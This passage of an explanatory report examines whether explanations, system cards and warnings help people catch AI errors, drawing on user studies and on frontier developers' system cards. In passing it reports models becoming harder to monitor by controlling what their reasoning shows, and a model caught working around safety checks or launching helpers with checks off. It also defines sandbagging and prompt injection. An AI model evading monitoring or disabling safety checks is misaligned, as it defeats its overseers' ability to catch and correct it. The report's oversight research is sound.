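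Educated readers can also struggle with charts of feature weights. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, participants found the format confusing, and one called it "too difficult for me". Yet one participant thought that customers could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation. This is plausible for some errors. If the loan applicant has never paid late, she only needs to see "last late payment: 8 months ago" to know that the bank has the wrong record, even if she doesn't understand the −9.

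### Understanding an explanation and catching an error

A loan clerk has a harder task than the applicant. The clerk might understand all four weights and still approve a mistaken refusal, because the weights show what affected the score but not whether it is correct.

Experiments suggest that people can understand an AI system better without becoming better at judging when it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2019), as cited by Xuan and colleagues (2023), found that people understood a university admissions program better when they could interact with the explanation or see the program's workings. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people could predict a simpler model's output more accurately but were no better at catching its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that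 explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint performance of people and system.

Chatbots can make explanations interactive in a way earlier systems could not, but they haven't solved this problem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people ten loan applications. People first decided alone, then saw advice from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time, after which they could change their decision. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore several types of explanation through a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed menus or a chatbot running on GPT-4.

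| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Gave up a wrong decision when the advice was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right decision when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The explanations made people give way more often in both situations, and the share of right decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. A second menu chatbot, which steered people towards the features they had relied on, gave similar results. The last row matters most for oversight because it shows how often people who were right kept to their decision. They did so more than half the time with only the advice, but about one time in nine after talking to the GPT-4 chatbot, even though the chatbot group had spent about an hour on the study, nearly three times as long as the group with only the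 advice.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. They also report that users of the GPT-4 chatbot had the worst understanding of which features mattered. That result is less certain, because the researchers compared the system's top features with those people said had guided their own decisions. Somebody who understood the system perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

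A one-paragraph explanation can also lead people to follow an AI's wrong predictions more often. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a paragraph it wrote to explain the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The paragraphs made no significant difference to how often people were right. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral paragraph, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. This happened even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

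People may find an explanation reassuring simply because it is there. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models standing in for human readers became more confident but no more accurate when given explanations of electricity forecasts. Text with no useful content also raised their confidence. Because the readers were models, this is only a hint about how people react.

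### Explanations, sources and contradictions

When people ask chatbots for facts, the explanation is the supporting detail that follows the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with answers from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

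| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is a step towards appropriate reliance. The links were real and mostly accurate, unlike some chatbots' links. They helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not click.

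Explanations also made people less curious. When people saw a right answer without an explanation, 71 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28 per cent did when they also saw an explanation. The figures were almost the same for wrong answers, when a question would have been most useful.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, adding one raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If these figures are taken at face value, explanations would increase the total number of right answers if the chatbot were right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that current systems exceed that rate. An overseer whose job is to catch wrong answers would still do better with sources alone.

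Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. A visible contradiction is a useful warning, though most people missed or ignored it. An editor who tidies up a chatbot's explanation should not remove the contradiction and leave the wrong answer.

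### Clear but untrue

Kim and colleagues produced their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph in both cases. When no sources were shown, people rated the explanations 5.5 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Even an explanation that supports a right answer may not describe how the chatbot reached it. In an earlier part of the same study, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT, and nine believed its responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. Kim and colleagues agree with the three. They note that nobody can reliably check such an account without access to the system's internals, and that research has often found these accounts unfaithful.

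Suppose a bank's system deducts points for an applicant's late payment, income and postcode, but its explanation mentions only the first two. She could pass any comprehension test on that explanation and still not know that her address counted against her. Xuan and colleagues' 2023 paper describes research in which explanations were deliberately designed to make an unfair system look fair.

An auditor with access to the bank's system can catch some of this by rerunning the application with €3,000 more in income, or with a different postcode, and comparing the scores. This tests a claim about what would change the result. A chatbot's description of its own reasoning is much harder to check, and rewriting it in plainer words does not make it more accurate.

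The problem may be growing with the most advanced models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Jack Lindsey of the AI developer Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's inner workings has proved hard to obtain. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

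## Can a non-specialist use a system card?

Officials who approve an AI system rarely see explanations of its individual decisions. They rely mainly on the developer's system card, which they can only partly use without training. A patient lay reader can usually find out whether the developer tested for a particular danger, but will find it much harder to learn how often the system fails or whether those failures matter for the organisation's intended use.

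### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards as documents of a page or two that developers would publish with each model, including how well it works for different groups of people. But a study of the cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, found that developers tended to describe the training and neglect the evaluations (cited in Bogucka et al.).

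The largest developers now publish system cards closer in length to a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to at least 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to organisations it has vetted. At the reading speed assumed earlier for the vendor's sixty pages, the card would take nearly six hours to read.

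| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Whether the model could help make weapons, speed up AI research or act against its developer's wishes |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | How well it finds and exploits software flaws |
| Harmful requests | 18 | How it responds to dangerous questions, users in distress and political topics |
| Agents | 13 | Whether people can misuse or hijack it when it works on its own |
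| Alignment | 49 | Whether it deceives, cheats or evades monitoring |
| Welfare | 27 | How it describes its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | How it scores on coding, science, office work and health |

Factual errors, which a welfare department would probably care about most, take up about one page of the alignment part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar proportions. Of its more than 70 pages, about one covers false statements and 28 cover whether people and programs can monitor the model's reasoning. Developers write these cards largely about dangers to society as a whole, so the cards are more useful to a legislator than to a city official.

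Newer cards follow this pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, goes through the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card's first six parts cover the same subjects in the same order. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also from November, is a set of linked web pages with a PDF version. It opens with a "Safety Overview", like the GPT-6 Astra card, whose overview fills about two pages.

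Google keeps its cards much shorter. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, calls them "simple, structured overviews" and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon updated in October 2026. The July card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, covers the model's known limitations in a few lines. It warns that the model may have the usual faults of such systems, "such as hallucinations" (made-up statements), and may sometimes be slow. For more about its limitations, the reader has to open an earlier model's card. A board member could read those lines in half a minute but would learn almost nothing relevant to a purchase.

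Customers are more likely to see a product's announcement page than its system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the model's achievements, including solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and then gives the price. "Safety and alignment" is fourth in its list of five sections.

### A summary for people who follow the field

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a four-page executive summary of about 1,400 words, which most adults could read in six or seven minutes. It is the obvious place for a board member to start, but it isn't a plain language summary. It explains a few terms, such as "CB-1 capabilities", which mean that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it doesn't define "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI system that reads it)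 or "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test).

An editor could quickly fix the vocabulary, but the missing quantities are a more serious problem, because the summary mostly compares the model with earlier ones. The model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", and its filters block fewer harmless requests than those of Fable 5 did at launch. Specialists may remember the earlier rates from older cards. Other readers can't tell how common either problem is, just as a patient who reads that a drug cuts strokes by nearly half can't tell how likely a stroke was without it.

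The summary does include one useful rate. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety checks, or starting helper programs with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it examined. That is fewer than 100 cases per million outputs, but the summary doesn't say how many outputs were examined, so the reader can't tell how many cases Anthropic found.

Ratings in words are no easier to interpret. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that the model's own behaviour leads to catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but the summary gives no probability for either term. Even Anthropic has mixed them up. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 gave the rating as "low" until 25 June, when, according to its changelog, Anthropic changed it to "very low" to match the body of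 the card, so anyone who had read only the summary before then had the wrong rating.

Comparing developers is harder still, because their labels can measure different things. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. Anthropic called the risk from Mythos 5.1 in nearly the same area, automated AI research, "low". OpenAI's label grades what a model can do, and its card covers safeguards separately, while Anthropic's label grades the risk. A board choosing between the two companies might miss this difference and conclude that Anthropic's model is much safer, even though the same model could correctly be rated "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's.

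A board should also know who did the testing, and the card makes this clear. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for some.

### What happened when people read cards

Three studies have given non-specialists some kind of card, but none used a developer's 200-page system card.

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan et al., 2022) reports interviews with 30 people in two studies, the first with specialists in machine learning and AI ethics, the second with analysts who use language-processing models at work but have no formal training in them. Participants thought aloud as they used ordinary cards and interactive ones, which let them try the model on their own examples. The researchers concluded that interactivity and careful design, including well-placed warnings, helped the analysts orient themselves. The interviews can't show how many readers would understand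 a card. The analysts also work with data for a living, so a councillor would probably find the same cards harder.

Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) compared short and long versions of a model card among non-experts. As Bogucka and colleagues summarise the results, people found the longer versions less understandable, but the short version made the AI system seem slightly less trustworthy. Both results are readers' opinions. A vendor who knew that the short version lowered trust might prefer to publish a longer one.

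Bogucka and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, in which people wrote emails for or against an AI system. Their "impact assessment card" fits a system's purpose, benefits, risks, data and accuracy on one page. Twelve people in focus groups drew up the requirements for the card. The researchers kept most phrases to 11 words or fewer and added a coloured bar showing the system's risk class under the EU's AI Act and a code that links to a full report.

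The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, all in the United States. Each person wrote two emails, using the card for one system and a conventional report for the other. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each email was based on.

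| | Email mark with report | Email mark with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The times include reading and writing. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers or compliance experts who had the report, so the document mattered more than the reader's training.

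The marking scheme may have favoured the card, though. Top marks went to emails with varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations, and the card has much the same headings, so someone could do well by taking a point from each box. Participants could also recommend or oppose either system, so there was no right answer, and a writer who mistook a rare fault for a common one could still have earned a 5.

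One participant, a member of the public, complained that filled-in boxes were no use without an explanation. Another, a developer, thought the card was so simple that it might be missing something.

The researchers also drew up a card closer to the benefits office's case, for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, but they did not test it on readers. Their template mainly reports a system's accuracy. For the city's scoring system, that would be the vendor's "about 90 per cent", which does not show how few flagged claims are faulty. The template has room for other measures, so a city that adopted it should insist on including the share of flagged claims that are faulty.

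AI "nutrition labels" go further in the same direction, and Bogucka and colleagues describe two of them. AI Nutrition Facts covers topics such as the type of model, how the service uses and keeps data, and whether a human oversees it. The Open Ethics Label covers where the data comes from, the algorithms and the kind of reasoning they use. Neither description mentions how often the service is wrong.

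Food labels work partly because 100 grams of a biscuit contains the same amount of sugar wherever it is eaten. An AI system's error rate changes with the people and cases it is used on, so a label the developer prints once can't give the figure a particular office needs. The label can still give facts that stay the same everywhere, such as whether the company keeps what users type.

### One finding, rewritten for a board

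Suppose the city is considering a chatbot built on Claude Fable 5.1 to answer benefits officers' questions about the rules for housing support. A member of the board that must approve it finds a relevant result in Anthropic's executive summary. On "closed-book factual questions", the model "abstains less often than Mythos 5, giving both more correct and more incorrect answers". According to the same sentence, its net accuracy score is slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and ahead of all other Claude models.

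The decision depends on several things besides the model's ranking, though the board member may take second place among many models as good news.

| What the board member needs to know | What the summary provides |
|---|---|
| How many answers in 100 were wrong | No figure |
| Whether the questions resembled the officers' questions | Only that they were factual |
| Whether the model could look things up | No, "closed-book" means that it had to answer from memory |
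| Whether this is the version the city would buy | No, Anthropic tested Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards |
| How it compares with what officers use now | Comparisons with other Claude models only |
| How sure the result is | The gap to Mythos 5 could be chance |

The net score also hides a change that matters to officers. Such scores usually subtract wrong answers from right ones. If this one does, the new model's extra answers, on questions Mythos 5 would have left unanswered, were wrong about as often as they were right. Some invented figures show the effect.

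| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 56 |
| Wrong | 10 | 17 |
| No answer | 40 | 27 |
| Net score | 40 | 39 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 17% | 23% |

The net score hardly changes, but an officer who trusts every answer the model gives will be misled more often. She knows to look in the rule book when the model gives no answer, but not when it gives a wrong one.

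A plain version for the board might run:

> Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions without letting it look anything up. It answered more of them than the previous model, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. On a score that accounts for both, the two models were too close to separate, and both beat Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's summary does not include the number of wrong answers or the subjects of the questions. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.1. We would get Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards.

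This rewrite is about two and a half times as long as Anthropic's sentence, largely because it states what the original leaves out or assumes readers know. Rewriting all 1,400 words this way would produce about 3,500, so a useful version for the board has to drop most of the findings, which carries the dangers already described for any summary. The parts on cybersecurity and weapons could probably go, because the board isn't deciding whether the model should exist.

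The board can also use the rewrite to work out what to ask for. Whoever prepares it should look for the number of wrong answers in the body of the card, where the section on factual errors starts on page 122. The city would probably connect the chatbot to its own rule book, so a test in which the model answers from memory would be a poor guide to its performance. The board would learn more if experienced officers put 200 real questions to the finished chatbot and checked the answers. If 10 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 9 per cent, and the board could decide in advance whether 9 per cent was acceptable.

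### Can experts read the cards for everyone else?

A developer might reply that system cards don't need lay readers. Few people read a company's accounts, because analysts and journalists read them on the public's behalf, and a system card that satisfies specialists gives such intermediaries more to work with than a simplified one would.

Relying on outside reviews works quite well for the most prominent models. Mowshowitz published a review of the Fable 5.2 card two days after the model's release, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's card, four days after that card appeared. The reviews also dispute the developer's conclusions, which a developer's own plain language summary is unlikely to do. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's view that Fable 5.2 falls short of its second threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have crossed it, a question shared by any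 board that wants to know what should trigger a halt.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic got the answer wrong on another threshold, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. The review cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI had made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. A legislator could not have found that objection by reading the card, however plainly Anthropic had written it.

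The arrangement depends first on the developer publishing a card. Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, but Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune later reported that an AI governance expert had criticised the eventual card as meagre. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Laws such as California's now require some of these reports, but an intermediary can't pass on a test result that the developer left out. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards have become the documents through which developers answer to the public, even when the evidence that matters most for decisions isn't public.

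Experts also need time to read a system card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the website LessWrong, says the card for that model is 319 pages long and that the review skips parts of it, including whatever had changed little since the three previous cards. Mowshowitz likewise concentrates on what is new. That suits regular readers, but a board buying its first chatbot also needs to know about old faults. If every version of a model has made up facts, a board that relied on reviews of the latest card might never read about it.

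Most reviews are also written for people who already know the field. Mowshowitz's review of Fable 5.2 has 37 headings, among them "Friendly Gradient Hacker" and "Chain of Thought Controllability", so a councillor would need somebody to explain it. The general press is easier to follow but may report only the risk ratings. EconoTimes' article on GPT-6.2 takes about a minute to read and leads with the ratings. Its readers learn that OpenAI rated both versions of the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which sounds alarming, but a hospital board would still not know whether to act.

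Regulators are better placed than journalists to check a system card because they can sometimes demand evidence that developers don't publish. But a regulator's decision that a model may stay on the market doesn't establish whether it suits a particular welfare office, which depends on that office's cases and staff.

The greatest weakness is that most systems have no reviewers. Google DeepMind's index lists 27 model cards that it published or updated between January and early November 2026, including cards for small models that few journalists would write about. The vendor of the city's scoring system is even less well known, and no newsletter will cover its sixty-page document.

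The city could create its own intermediary. If forty cities use the same system, they could jointly pay an independent specialist to read the vendor's document, question the vendor, and write two pages for each kind of overseer, starting from the decisions those overseers have to make. The cost to each city would be small. Unlike a reviewer who writes for the public, the specialist could also ask the officers afterwards what they had understood.

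## Do warnings on AI output change what people do?

General warnings, such as the words "can make mistakes" under a chatbot's text box, seem to change behaviour little. Warnings have more effect when they tell readers something new or prompt them to check an answer. However, nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

| Kind of warning | Example | Where it appears |
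|---|---|---|
| Standing line | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Beside every answer |
| Warning tied to one answer | "The system has not read the letter in this file" | Only where it applies |
| Doubt in the answer itself | "I'm not sure, but it seems…" | In the chatbot's own words |
| AI label | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | On a conversation or a piece of content |

A good trial of a warning would measure whether people notice it, whether they doubt wrong answers more, and whether they also doubt right answers more, but few trials measure all three.

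### Why constant warnings fade

Drawing on earlier research, Todkar (2026) explains in *The Transparency Trap* that people are less likely to notice a warning when it is repeated. If the benefits officer closes forty files a day, she will see the same warning about 8,800 times in a 220-day working year, and most of the time nothing bad will happen when she ignores it. People learn to stop noticing such alarms, a pattern researchers call *alarm fatigue*. Even if she keeps reading the warning, it can't help her decide which scores to doubt, because it appears beside right and wrong ones alike.

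A warning that appears only on certain cases and names something to check avoids part of this problem. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they describe, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Few studies have tested such targeted warnings, so the evidence for them is promising but limited.

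Making a general warning more prominent may not make it more effective. Todkar asked 52 people to rate short advice texts with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. Their average rating of its influence was 3.4 out of 5 for the bold version and 3.1 when there was no disclaimer. The sample was small, but the 3.1 rating is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of how a warning affected them. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

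### Doubting everything equally

A warning can make people more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. This table uses invented counts to show what a reader might do with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| General warning | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Specific warning | 78 | 40 | 138 |

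A right decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Both warnings stop the reader from accepting 20 wrong answers, so a study that counted only wrong answers accepted would rate them equally. But the general warning also makes the reader reject 20 right answers they would otherwise have accepted, and leaves them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether general suspicion does harm depends on how often the system is right. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right and readers accepted them at the rates in the table, the general warning would cut correct decisions from 760 to 600. In the benefits office, where only 40 of 135 flagged claims are faulty, the same warning would raise correct decisions about flagged claims from 70 to 81, but it would also double the faulty claims that officers let through, from 8 to 16.

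### Trials that counted both kinds of answer

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for a standing warning. In the study, 419 US adults saw 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle inventions and six contained blatant ones. In one case, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the blatant version changed it to neon green. For half the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

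| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted subtle inventions | 25% | 32% |
| Spotted blatant inventions | 48% | 57% |
| Average accuracy rating of genuine answers, out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning therefore increased people's doubt about wrong answers but not right ones. They still missed about two-thirds of the subtle inventions and were as likely as before to "like" or share invented answers. The researchers did not report whether people noticed the warning. They also asked everyone to judge the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when using a chatbot for a task.

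Two other experiments measured whether people followed the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and could change their answer. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence, and a third got an argument that only hinted at the answer.

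In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an AI expressing doubt in its own answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but…".

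| Warning | Followed wrong advice, without → with | Followed right advice, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Hinted answer (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |
| First-person doubt (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| Impersonal doubt (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% |

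Highlighting and hints seem to have had much the same effect as the general warning in the invented table, although the drop in following right advice could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. That result is fragile because the reminder brought no clear improvement on a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. It also did not significantly raise the share of right final answers on either task. People saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt it would keep working in long-term use.

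The results for first-person doubt are better than one might expect, since the researchers had added the doubt at random and it gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It probably led people to check the answers. Participants could use any source they liked, and those in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. In the logic test, the researchers had asked people not to consult other sources, so a warning could at most make them think again.

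When the AI was right, impersonal doubt lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 95 to 83 per cent, and first-person doubt lowered it by about four points. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, and most of their overreliance on the AI remained. They still followed 52 per cent of its wrong answers, while people without AI gave those same wrong answers only 35 per cent of the time.

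### Showing how sure the model is

If a system expressed doubt at random, officers would soon learn that the doubt meant nothing and ignore it. A better system would express doubt only when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, which provides some of the information this requires, but their ordinary prose does not convey it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Longer explanations made readers more confident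 but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. An officer in that position could at least pass the doubtful case to someone else.

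Wording that expresses confidence or doubt strongly affects whether people rely on an answer, so it has to be accurate. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent that began "I am certain it's". But models don't assess their own answers well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against treating a model's confident wording as a reliable probability unless someone has checked it for the task.

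A well-tested confidence score may not be enough either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If ten answers each carry a score of 80 per cent, the reader can expect two to be wrong but doesn't know which ones.

### Labels that tell people what they already know

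The European Union's AI Act now requires this kind of warning for chatbots, in the form of an AI label, but the evidence that such labels change anyone's mind is poor. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message moved support by almost 10 points out of 100. Of those told that an AI had written the message, 95 per cent believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was. Earlier results vary more. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, though such judgements don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

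*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a more informative notice. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label plus the bot's actual instructions, which told it what to argue for and how to persuade people, and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

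| | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the people who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it, so it didn't fail because they overlooked it. But at least 98 per cent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Seeing the bot's instructions did, and it halved the effect. However, those instructions included an order to conceal the bot's purpose, which is unusually damning, and a milder disclosure might do less. The experiment also can't show whether people became better judges of arguments, because it did not separate good arguments from bad ones. The bot argued with facts and evidence, so some people may have rejected sound points along with weak ones.

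Warning people about AI output does not always change what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot designed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger banners warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of them added that this can harm relationships. Both lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, so people had evidently noticed them, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they meant to make amends.

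The contrast between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The stronger banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations and their trust by 0.11 to 0.18, with overlapping margins of error. The banners may still have a small benefit, but neither included a suggested action, such as asking the chatbot for the other person's side of the story.

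### The disappearing medical disclaimer

By 2025, AI models had largely stopped including disclaimers in their medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for disclaimer phrases, such as reminders that the model is no substitute for a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025 for models that interpret images.

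These figures cover only disclaimers in the answers themselves, not a permanent disclaimer elsewhere on the screen. They end in 2025 and may not describe the models on sale in December 2026. More recent research gives little reason to think that restoring a general disclaimer would protect many patients. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 invented conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Depending on the conversation, between 11 and 36 per cent thought that inaccurate advice was accurate. The study did not vary disclaimers independently of the advice, and no clinician checked the answers, so it is weak evidence either way.

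The decline may still matter, because disclaimers on a quarter of answers could have marked the riskier ones if models had used them that way, which a line beside every answer can't do. Companies may also value general warnings as legal protection, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that such warnings provide much. They cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

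### A warning for someone who can override

The benefits officer already knows that the score comes from a computer and that computers make mistakes. A useful warning would tell her what is different about the claim in front of her. Suppose that 50 of the 135 flagged claims involve irregular income, and that investigators found 44 of those 50 to be sound. The screen could then show this warning on such claims and no others:

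> This claimant's income changes from month to month. Of the last 50 flagged claims like this one, 44 were sound. The system has not read the letters in the file. Read them and compare the payslips with the claim before you decide whether to refer it.

The warning states the error rate for similar cases, what information the system lacked and what she can do about it. She also learns something when there is no warning, because 34 of the 85 flagged claims without one (40 per cent) are faulty, compared with 12 per cent of those with one. The department would have to take these counts from its own investigations and keep them up to date.

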